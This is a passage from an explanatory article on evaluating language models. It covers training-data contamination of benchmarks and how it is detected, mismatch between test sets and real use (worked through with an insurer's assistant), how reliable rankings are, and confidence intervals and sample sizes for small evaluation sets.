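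This is conclusive evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. It does not show how many tasks, and OpenAI does not estimate how much the leaks raised the scores. Bad tests also lower the score, while leaked solutions raise it. The two faults interact, because a leaked solution helps most when the tests require something that nobody could have guessed.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder leaks, none of them a complete official fix. The older benchmark is still in use, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

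### How detection works, and where it fails

If a model can be made to recite a test, that is strong evidence that the test was in its training data, but a model that doesn't recite the test may still have been trained on it. Most other detection methods either search the training data for the test or look for traces of it in the model's behaviour.

If the training data is available, the obvious method is to search it for text shared with the test set. A developer might remove any document that shares 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters with a test item. This catches many straightforward copies if the developer applies it properly. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in data that the Olmo team used for the last stage of training. The team has since fixed the error.

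Semantic duplicates mostly get past such filters. Spiesberger and colleagues tested seven filters, including published procedures from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, on duplicates they had already confirmed. The most effective, the 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All seven together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it filtered its training data against a benchmark even when most of the reworded copies remain.

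Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they use membership tests, which infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. Many of these tests rely on the probability the model assigns to each successive word, which tends to be higher for text it has trained on. But the probability is also higher for text that is easy to predict, and the result for a single question is too noisy to be much use. The insurer could not have identified its 60 leaked questions this way. Newer methods combine weak signals across a whole dataset.

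Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew the right answer. Of 335 verdicts, 201 were correct, or 60%. Each method failed for a different reason:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has certainly not seen. With well-matched texts it was right 28 times out of 32. With real benchmarks it wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two of them, probably because the comparison texts differed in style or difficulty.
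- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the comparison texts. With 2,000 documents to learn from, that model wrote poor imitations, and the method got 12 of 32 verdicts right, fewer than a coin would. With far more text it got 23.
- CoDeC checks whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset makes it less confident, which suggests that it already knows the material. It gave nearly the same scores to the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and the part it had not.

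Contamination was no easier to detect in specialist sets. Seven medical models had trained on questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and LLM Dataset Inference missed the contamination in all seven. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these detection tests can't yet replace a developer's own account of its training data.

All three methods need the model's word probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. Black-box methods use only the model's output. The most recent comes from Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), who adapted the idea behind CoDeC in *Uncovering the Tells*. They ask a model to predict the next token at a chosen point in a document, once with just the preceding text and once with extracts from similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to help with unfamiliar text, because they show what such documents look like, but with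 memorised text they tend to turn right predictions into wrong ones.

Only about one position in ten changes, so Lau and colleagues focus on wording that the document shares with the extracts. They test 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes at most 3,200 requests. On 11 open models with known training data, the method reached an average AUC of 0.95, meaning that a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in about 95% of pairs. Three earlier black-box methods reached between 0.56 and 0.73. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so differences between old and new text may explain some of that result.

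The method did not work on the five commercial-scale models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues suspect that strong models already predict common text so well that the extracts can barely change their predictions. If so, the method will become less effective as models improve. It also requires providers to let users write the opening of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn that option for newer models.

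### What an audit of 200 questions can find

Even a sound method has trouble with a set as small as the insurer's. LLM Dataset Inference, as Zarzecki and colleagues ran it, uses 250 texts from each side just to fit its classifier. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that an audit can be expected to find:

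smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions in the audit, and e measures how well the detector separates leaked questions from clean ones: the difference between their average detector scores, divided by the standard deviation among clean questions. The constant is set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real leak.

An experiment in the same paper gives possible values for e. Shihab and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions, in several forms, and measured the gap from each form. The table shows the formula's results for those gaps with a set of 200 questions. The third column assumes that the auditor knows the exact score on clean questions, and the last assumes that the auditor estimates it from 250 clean questions.

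| Form of the leak | Gap (e) | Detectable leak, clean average known | Detectable leak, 250 clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 1.01 | about 35 of 200 | about 47 of 200 |
| Paraphrased | 0.70 | about 50 of 200 | about 67 of 200 |
| Words in shuffled order | 0.44 | about 80 of 200 | about 107 of 200 |

A comparison with 250 clean questions would probably reveal the insurer's leak of 60 if the copies were exact, but might well miss it if they were paraphrases. When only the answers had leaked, the model was indistinguishable from one with no leak.

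The real limits are probably worse. Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the size of an audit in nine cases, and in every case the audit caught the leak less often than the intended 80%. An audit typically needed about 1.7 times as many questions as the formula gave. Their stricter test, which puts a guaranteed minimum on the share of leaked questions, would need between 3,500 and 79,000 questions in each group to certify a leak of 10% to 20%. Their gaps also come from a small model whose word probabilities they could read, and the insurer probably can't read those of a commercial assistant.

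An audit that finds no contamination in 200 questions is therefore weak evidence that the set is clean. Anyone who reports such a result should also report how much contamination the audit could have missed.

More simply, the insurer could score the assistant on the 250 clean questions, provided the same staff wrote them in the same way and kept them off outside services until the test. If the assistant gets 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, a leak is a likely explanation, and the insurer can estimate roughly how much it raised the score without access to any probabilities. The comparison would miss anything the assistant had learned from the leak about staff questions in general, since that would raise both scores. Labelling the new questions would also cost more than labelling the original set did, and they would still be written by staff rather than asked by customers.

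## Narrow distributions: when test questions differ from real use

Suppose the insurer sets aside the 60 leaked questions and keeps the other 140, on which the assistant scored 86.4%. Of these, 123 ask one thing about one policy. The other 17 are complicated, because they ask several things or leave out a detail that affects the answer. The insurer then runs a short pilot with real customers, sorts their messages in the same way, and finds that nearly half are complicated.

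| Kind of question | Right answers | Accuracy | Share of the 140 | Share of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 111 of 123 | 90.2% | 87.9% | 55% |
| Complicated | 10 of 17 | 58.8% | 12.1% | 45% |

If the assistant is as accurate on each kind of customer message as it was on the same kind of staff question, its accuracy in live traffic will be 0.55 × 90.2% + 0.45 × 58.8%, or about 76%. The staff's questions would then overstate live accuracy by 10 points, even with the leaked questions removed. The 76% is a rough figure because the 58.8%, which gets nearly half the weight, was measured on only 17 questions.

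### Calculating the gap

The same calculation works for any number of kinds. As before, let Q be the model's true performance on the evaluation set's mix of inputs and D its true performance in deployment. For each kind, let w be its share of the set and v its share of deployment, and let a be the model's accuracy on the set's version of that kind and b its accuracy on the real inputs. Then:

Q = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

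D = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …

The distribution gap is the difference between them, which splits into two parts:

Q − D = [(w₁ − v₁)a₁ + (w₂ − v₂)a₂ + …] + [v₁(a₁ − b₁) + v₂(a₂ − b₂) + …]

The first bracket is the error from having the wrong proportions of each kind of message. The insurer removed it by reweighting, replacing the set's shares with those of live traffic. The second bracket is the error from test items being easier or harder than real messages of the same kind. Reweighting does not correct this error, and the 76% was calculated as if it were zero.

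With two kinds, the first bracket is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in accuracy. For the insurer that is 0.329 × 31.4 points, or 10.3 points. Even badly wrong proportions don't distort the score if the model is equally accurate on both kinds. Sorting the questions into car and home insurance might therefore reveal a large mismatch that has no effect on the score, and miss the one that does. The insurer should choose kinds on which it expects the assistant's accuracy to differ.

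The insurer can measure what share of live messages are simple or complicated without knowing the right answers. Sorting a message this way is much quicker than working out whether a policy covers the loss. Real messages can therefore improve an estimate before anyone has labelled them with the right answers, provided that the insurer already has labelled questions of each kind.

How closely test questions match real use depends on which use is meant. The same 140 questions might match messages from insurance brokers, who know their policy numbers, much better than messages from customers. A claim about general ability doesn't specify a use, so an evaluator has no real proportions of question types by which to weight the results. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks for abilities such as "language understanding"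 to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything. The museum's door marked "Everything Else" leads outside, and its rooms cover only a few arbitrary categories, including one just for carrots.

In older machine-learning practice, researchers drew training and test data from one distribution and assumed that future data would come from it too, so they took the test score as an estimate of future performance. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that this assumption fails for generative AI and cannot be restored. They say there are so many possible inputs that even testing whether two distributions are the same may be meaningless. This is a fair objection to claims of exact equivalence, but the insurer only needs to identify a few kinds of question that differ in difficulty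 and know the share of questions in each.

Their point that an assistant affects the mix of messages it receives is harder to answer. Each message in a conversation depends on the model's previous reply, so an assistant that asks for a missing policy number will turn some complicated messages into simple ones. The shares that the insurer measured with one assistant may then be wrong for its replacement.

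### Four ways a set can differ from real use

People often call a test set "unrepresentative" without saying how. It can lack some kinds of input altogether, contain them in the wrong proportions, use tidier wording than real users do, or concentrate on hard cases. Reweighting can solve only the problem of wrong proportions.

An evaluation set can't measure the model's accuracy on a kind of input it leaves out. Suppose a tenth of the insurer's customers write in Spanish, and the staff wrote no Spanish questions. If the assistant gets 76% of the other messages right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 78%. That range is as wide as the missing share, so a rare kind of input can't change the average much. It can still matter a lot if errors on it are serious, as they would be for messages from customers reporting an injury.

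Benchmarks often have the wrong mix of questions because their makers choose it for their own reasons. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of prompts on which a judge compares chatbots' replies. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlpacaEval consists mostly of general chat, while Arena-Hard limits general chat to 30% and has more programming and mathematics. Both have few prompts about law or medicine.

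Raju and colleagues built a set of 1,573 prompts by taking about 100 from each of 14 categories, a form of stratified sampling. Equal shares are unlikely to match any real deployment either, but they provide enough prompts to measure every category, and a deployer can then apply its own weights. Results for categories with few prompts were too unstable to tell which model was better, so the team topped up any with fewer than 90 to 100. The insurer could likewise write more of the complicated questions and fewer of the single ones, as long as it reweighted the results.

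Tidy wording affects accuracy among questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a member of the insurer's staff might write "Does Home Plus cover damage from a burst pipe?", while a customer might write "kitchen flooded, am I ok??" Both are single questions about the same loss, but the customer hasn't named the policy or said where the water came from.

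Selecting hard cases usually has the opposite effect. Arena-Hard grouped prompts from a public chatbot site by topic and had a model score each group for difficulty, creativity and the reasoning it required. Hard prompts help tell strong models apart, since every model gets the same mark on easy ones. But the resulting score doesn't measure how often a model succeeds with ordinary prompts, and whether it predicts behaviour in deployment has to be tested separately.

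The insurer can't tell from its test results which of these two problems it has. Suppose the 17 complicated questions are tidier than customers' messages, and the assistant would get only 45% of real complicated messages right. Its accuracy in live traffic would then be 70% rather than 76%. But if staff chose the 17 because an earlier chatbot had failed on them, the assistant might get 75% of real complicated messages right, and 83% of all messages. To find out, somebody has to check the assistant's replies to a sample of real messages.

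### Narrow samples and familiar patterns

A model can also do well on a test set through distributional contamination, meaning it was trained on questions of the same type. Unlike narrow sampling, this depends on the model's training data, so the same questions can inflate one model's score and not another's.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) separated the two effects by changing only the format of the questions. It used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually score both by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, models from after November 2023 did no better than older models trained with the same amount of computing power.

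The team then listed the four answers under each question and asked the models to pick one, as in an ordinary multiple-choice exam. The newer models now led by 12 percentage points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised test items are unlikely to explain this lead, because the questions and answers were the same in both formats. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, their lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 1 when the team instead removed the list of options.

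A multiple-choice exam can overstate how well a model performs in deployment for two reasons. Few users give a chatbot four possible answers to choose from, so the exam is a narrow sample of what people ask, whichever model is tested. It also favours models trained on the format.

Suppose two assistants each get 111 of the insurer's 123 single questions right. The first has read the policies. The second has trained on thousands of insurance questions of the form "Does this policy cover that loss?" and has learned that the answer is usually no if the question mentions gradual damage. Staff could rewrite the 123 questions without the usual formula, for example by having the customer describe a stain that has been spreading since spring. The first assistant's score should hardly change, while the second's should fall. The new wording needs to be as clear as the old, since a drop on messy wording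 might only mean that messy questions are harder.

Because of this difference, reweighting works only for the first assistant. Its 90.2% is a reasonable estimate of accuracy on customers' single questions, so the insurer can give it a weight of 55%. The second assistant's 90.2% estimates accuracy on questions in the staff's style, and a new weight won't correct that. Adding the missing kinds of question fixes a narrow sample for as long as customers keep asking the same things, but when the problem is familiarity with a pattern, new questions fix it only until developers train on questions like them.

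### How benchmarks sample, and the evidence from medicine

Random sampling gets the proportions right on average, but only 7.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it alone. At least 27% used convenience sampling (taking whatever data was readily available), and 12.3% used nothing else. More benchmarks deliberately picked items from a defined space of tasks (55.2%) or filtered a larger collection by set rules (46.2%). These methods can ensure that a set includes every important kind of input, but they don't reproduce how often each kind occurs.

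Even a random sample represents only the collection it came from. One benchmark in the review randomly sampled informal text from academic papers to test whether models can rewrite it formally. People who ask a chatbot for help with their prose may write quite differently. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks' makers compared their results with a more realistic setting, so for most of these benchmarks nobody has measured the difference.

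Medicine has the best statistics on how rarely evaluators use real data. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, April 2024) examined 519 studies of language models in healthcare and found that 5% had used data from real patient care. The rest used exam questions, short case descriptions written by clinicians, or questions written by other experts. The studies most often tested medical knowledge (44.5%), for instance with licensing exam questions.

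Some kinds of work were almost absent from the studies. Writing prescriptions and assigning billing codes each appeared in only one of the 519 studies (0.2%), and taking clinical notes in 0.8%. Only 3.3% examined conversation, even though developers promote medical chatbots as a way to talk to patients. The review repeats another team's comparison of such testing to certifying a car for the road using multiple-choice questions.

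A larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found a higher share of real data. Of the 4,609 peer-reviewed studies it covered, published up to September 2025, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials, which randomly assign people or cases to different conditions and then track the outcomes.

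The rise from 5% to 23% probably overstates the improvement. Bedi and colleagues included preprints and classified most studies from their titles and abstracts, while Chen and colleagues used language models to sort a much larger collection, so the two teams may have differed in what they counted as real data. Both figures are also shares of studies, so they show how rarely researchers test models on real data but not how much a typical exam score overstates performance on it.

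The difference is likely to be large in medicine. A clinician who writes a case description knows which symptoms matter and includes them, while a patient may leave out the decisive one or bury it under three others that worry them more. Even if the kinds and their shares were perfect, a in the formula could still be well above b. Real records don't entirely solve this problem, because they usually contain what a clinician thought worth writing down. They are a good match for a tool that summarises records, but a poorer one for a chatbot that talks to patients.

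Building a test set around actual work helps evaluators include kinds of questions they would otherwise miss. *MedHELM* (2025) starts from a classification of medical tasks developed with clinicians, and includes both public and private medical records. A list of tasks like this shows evaluators which tasks have no test items. To match the proportions found in real use, they would still need to know how often each task comes up in a particular hospital.

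Even a test set that perfectly matches real use can't measure everything that matters in deployment. Bedi and colleagues cite a study of a system that drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used the drafts only 20% of the time on average, and they reported less burnout but saved no time. An accuracy score for the drafts, however realistic the messages, would not have predicted these results, because they depended on what clinicians did with the drafts.

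### Wrong level, right ranking?

The main objection to worrying about the distribution gap is that people mostly use benchmarks to compare models. If a set overstates every model by 10 points, the best model still comes first. For two models A and B:

D(A) − D(B) = [Q(A) − Q(B)] − [gap(A) − gap(B)]

A test ranks two models correctly unless it overestimates the higher-scoring model, relative to the other, by more than the difference in their scores. A large gap between test scores and performance in real use doesn't change the ranking if the gap is the same for all the models.

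Evidence from image recognition strongly supports this view. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019. Models scored lower on the new version, but Sculley and colleagues point out that they stayed in almost the same order. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, rankings on the public leaderboard were also a good guide to rankings on private data, even with thousands of teams competing on the same test.

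*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reviews common criticisms of benchmarks, including that results often fail to carry over to the real world. In a summary of the book published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these criticisms but argues that rankings have been much more reliable than scores. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific contribution of benchmarks has been rankings, not scores.

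Hardt does not have this confidence about language models. In the ImageNet experiments, every model was trained on the same data, so none could be better prepared than another. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

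Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how much unequal preparation can distort a comparison. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same computing power, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the team gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the difference fell to about half a point on each. Older models with this training scored 9 and 22 points higher than older models without it, close to the newer models' original advantage.

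Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia research models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend, and a model's score depended on computing power and hardly at all on its family. An evaluator who trusted the original ranking would have concluded that Qwen's developers had found a much better way to train models, when much of the difference came from practice.

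Rankings also vary from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically ordered about three quarters of model pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Agreement was not much higher between benchmarks on the same subject, at 0.62 for the two medical benchmarks and 0.55 for the two mathematics benchmarks.

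Equal preparation raised the average agreement to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in preparation and not from models having different strengths. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this remedy to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Other athletes took up altitude training, and the organisers didn't ban it.

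Ranking models after equal training shows which has the most potential, which is useful to a company that plans to train the winner on its own data. An insurer that buys a finished assistant instead needs to know how well it performs now, including any advantage from practice that carries over to customers' questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they come is still useful for this purpose. Their experiment shows that rankings transfer between benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks were multiple-choice, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and they did not check the rankings against real use.

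The make-up of a test set can change how even leading chatbots rank. Raju and colleagues compared how three test sets ranked ten highly rated models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people send their own prompts to two models and vote for the better reply. The rank correlation was 0.92 for their own set, 0.30 for AlpacaEval and 0.19 for Arena-Hard. The mix of prompts may not explain all of this, because the team also changed the instructions to the judge, and small differences can easily reorder ten closely matched models. Still, a deployer choosing the top model might have chosen a different one depending on the set.

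### When a ranking is enough

The insurer's own ranking of assistants could be wrong. A second assistant gets 106 of the 123 single questions and 12 of the 17 complicated ones right, for a total of 118, or 84.3%. The first assistant gets three more right. But when the questions are weighted to match live traffic, the second scores 79% and the first 76%. The second assistant's score drops by about 5 points instead of 10 because it does better on complicated questions.

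If these accuracies are right, the second assistant is better whenever complicated messages make up more than about 26% of traffic, so the insurer doesn't need to know whether the true share is 40% or 50% to choose. In this respect, the ranking is easier to get right than each assistant's overall accuracy, because it can stay correct despite a fairly large error in the weights. If one assistant were better at both kinds of question, the weights wouldn't affect the ranking, but the insurer would still be assuming that the assistant that does better on staff questions also does better on customers' messages of the same kind.

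Weighting by traffic also avoids a problem with general leaderboards. Hardt compares a benchmark that combines many tasks to an election in which each task votes on the models, and notes that adding weak models can change the order at the top. Nobody knows how much each task should count in such a benchmark, but a deployer knows roughly how much each should count for its own use. If the insurer weights each assistant's accuracy by the shares of its own traffic, testing a third, much worse assistant can't change the order of the first two.

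A ranking is enough for the insurer to choose which assistant to buy, or to check whether this month's version is better than last month's, but not to decide whether to launch an assistant at all. Suppose the insurer requires 80% accuracy and expects 10,000 messages a month. At 86%, the first assistant would pass and give about 1,400 wrong answers a month, while at 76% it would fail and give about 2,400. The second assistant, though the better of the two, would also fall just short.

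The gap between accuracy on test questions and accuracy in real use is especially likely to differ between an assistant and the people it might replace. Staff deal with incomplete messages every day and may lose less accuracy on them than a model does, so a ranking based on test questions may not hold in real use. Chen and colleagues counted 1,046 direct comparisons between language models and humans in medicine. The models outperformed the humans in 33% of them, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the level of training. An insurer making this comparison should have its claims handlers and the assistant answer the same sample of customers' messages, without telling the markers which answers came from the assistant.

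Accuracy on each kind of question can be more useful than the overall figure. If the insurer can recognise complicated messages when they arrive, it could send those to staff and let the first assistant answer the single questions, on which the insurer expects about 90% accuracy. It would then need to know each kind's share of traffic mainly to decide how many claims handlers to keep on the phones.

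## What a few hundred items can and cannot show

If the assistant had got 11 of the 17 complicated questions right instead of 10, the estimate for live traffic would have been 79% instead of 76%. A change that small could easily come from which questions the staff happened to write.

### The margin around a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a set as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. Suppose the assistant would get exactly 90% of all such staff questions right. A set of 200 would then produce 180 right answers on average, but the number would vary from set to set, and in about 95% of sets it would fall between 172 and 188. The standard error measures this spread:

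standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 90% accuracy with 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of such sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy.

The insurer has only one score and must estimate the unknown accuracy from it, which it can do with a 95% confidence interval. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Miller calculates the interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 85.8% to 94.2% for a score of 180 out of 200.

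The Wilson interval is a little more careful. It contains every accuracy p that satisfies

|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

so it calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy and not from the observed score. If the true accuracy were 85%, for example, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and a score of 90% would be about two standard errors too high. That puts 85% at the edge of the interval, which runs from about 85% to 93%.

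This interval covers only sampling error. More questions from the same staff would reduce that error, but not contamination or the distribution gap. If the staff wrote 20,000 questions of the same kind and the same share of them leaked, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but the score would still be close to 90%. The insurer's estimate for live traffic, 76%, is well below even the current, wider interval.

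### Very small sets and perfect scores

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is too poor for sets of fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. With 19 out of 20, the interval extends above 100%. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%.

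To measure how often the usual confidence intervals miss a model's true accuracy, researchers simulated evaluations in which they knew that accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Intervals from bootstrapping, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

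The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well at every size. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, then updates on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval for a single model's accuracy, and Bayesian intervals for comparing models or for questions that come in groups.

For the insurer's full set, the choice of formula moves each end of the interval by less than a percentage point. It matters more for the 17 complicated questions, where the usual formula gives 35% to 82% and Wilson gives 36% to 78%. Both intervals are so wide that the insurer can conclude little except that the assistant gets some complicated questions right and some wrong.

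### Correcting for narrowness makes smallness worse

When the insurer reweighted its results to match live traffic, the 17 complicated questions went from 12% of the score to 45%. The standard error is 2.7 points for the single questions and 11.9 for the complicated ones, so the margin on the reweighted score is

1.96 × √(0.55² × 2.7² + 0.45² × 11.9²) ≈ 11 points

Reweighting corrected an error of about 10 points, lowering the estimate from 86.4% to 76%, but it also widened the margin from about 6 points to 11. The new range is 65% to 87%, so the insurer can't tell whether the assistant meets its 80% requirement.

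*KinyaMed* (2026), which specifies a medical evaluation set, counts a threshold as met only if the lower end of the interval is above it. If a system's true accuracy is 86%, the set needs 710 items to have an 80% chance of showing, by this rule, that accuracy exceeds 82%. That calculation assumes the items are independent and in the right proportions.

The insurer can reduce its margin without writing that many questions if it writes complicated ones. Adding 64 of these would cut the margin from 11 points to under 6, assuming similar accuracy on them, while adding 64 single questions would cut it by only about a tenth of a point. The insurer could also use about 59 randomly chosen customer messages with correct verdicts, which would give an estimate as precise as the reweighted one without the distribution gap.

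### Comparing two assistants on the same questions

To choose between two assistants, the insurer needs to know the difference between their accuracies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exam results. If one model scored 60% on last year's exam and another scored 50% on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the gap. A paired comparison therefore gives both models the same questions and looks at the difference on each one.

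On the 140 questions that hadn't leaked, the first assistant got 121 right and the second got 118. Suppose only the first was right on 8 questions and only the second on 5, while on the other 127 they were both right or both wrong. With b = 8, c = 5 and n = 140, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n ≈ 5 points

If the insurer had treated the two results as separate scores, the margin would have been about 8 points, and reducing it to 5 would have taken about 2.7 times as many questions. Comparing the assistants question by question takes fewer because many questions are easy for both or hard for both.

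Even so, the first assistant's 2.1-point lead is well within the margin of error. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 13 disputed questions would give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 more than half the time. The second assistant's 3-point lead after reweighting is no more reliable. If 6 of the 13 disagreements were on complicated questions, the margin of error on that lead would be about 13 points.

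Miller gives a formula for planning a paired comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference ÷ (smallest difference of interest)²

An evaluation needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This assumes illustrative but plausible values for the variance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

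Part of the variance arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this part. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Wang's estimates for HumanEval, which has 164 problems, show what each step contributes for a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy:

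| Comparison | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points |
| Paired | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

These thresholds apply to an observed difference, so they are lower than Miller's figures, which also require a good chance of detecting a real one. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Averaging several answers to each question is therefore useful when new questions are hard to obtain but extra answers are easy to generate.

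Repeating questions helps more on some tasks than on others. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about formal logic, on which the tested models averaged about 83%. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. Repetition would therefore help less on the table task, where the evaluator needs more questions. If the insurer asks each of its 200 questions ten times, the 2,000 answers still cover only 200 questions.

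### Questions that share a source

All the intervals so far assume that each question is drawn independently. The staff may instead have taken 40 help pages and written five questions from each. An assistant that has misunderstood the page on water damage will tend to get all five of its questions wrong, so they provide less information than five questions on different pages. The standard correction, the design effect, gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

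effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five questions per page and a ρ of 0.3, the insurer's 200 questions give about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin of error on its 90% score grows from 4 points to 6.

GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates with different names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 of these problems and scored one model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first, but it contained the true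 score only about half the time.

With ρ at 0.74, 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. The gap between 9.2 and 2.7 is partly specific to this experiment, because 100 templates were a large share of those available, so results varied less from sample to sample. With an unlimited supply of templates, the ratio would have been about 2.8 instead of 3.5.

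Templates are an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project had a ρ of only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects were still worth only about 26 random tasks. Miller's standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages.

Evaluators can usually estimate this effect from the results, but not when there are very few sources. If all the questions come from one help page, the results can't show how the assistant would do on another. Qiu suggests taking ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark. For a typical SWE-bench system, three earlier submissions were nearly as good as ten. The insurer could take ρ from its previous chatbot's results, though ρ differs between systems.

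Shared sources aren't always labelled. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions, or questions whose text revealed the answer to another, in all the commonly used benchmarks they examined. PiQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with "push the door shut" as one answer and "shut the door" as the other. Their filter removed 7,386 of the 16,113 PiQA questions and 1,416 of the 10,042 from HellaSwag. These counts overstate the number of duplicates, because the team filtered aggressively to keep its contamination experiment clean.

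### Rare failures

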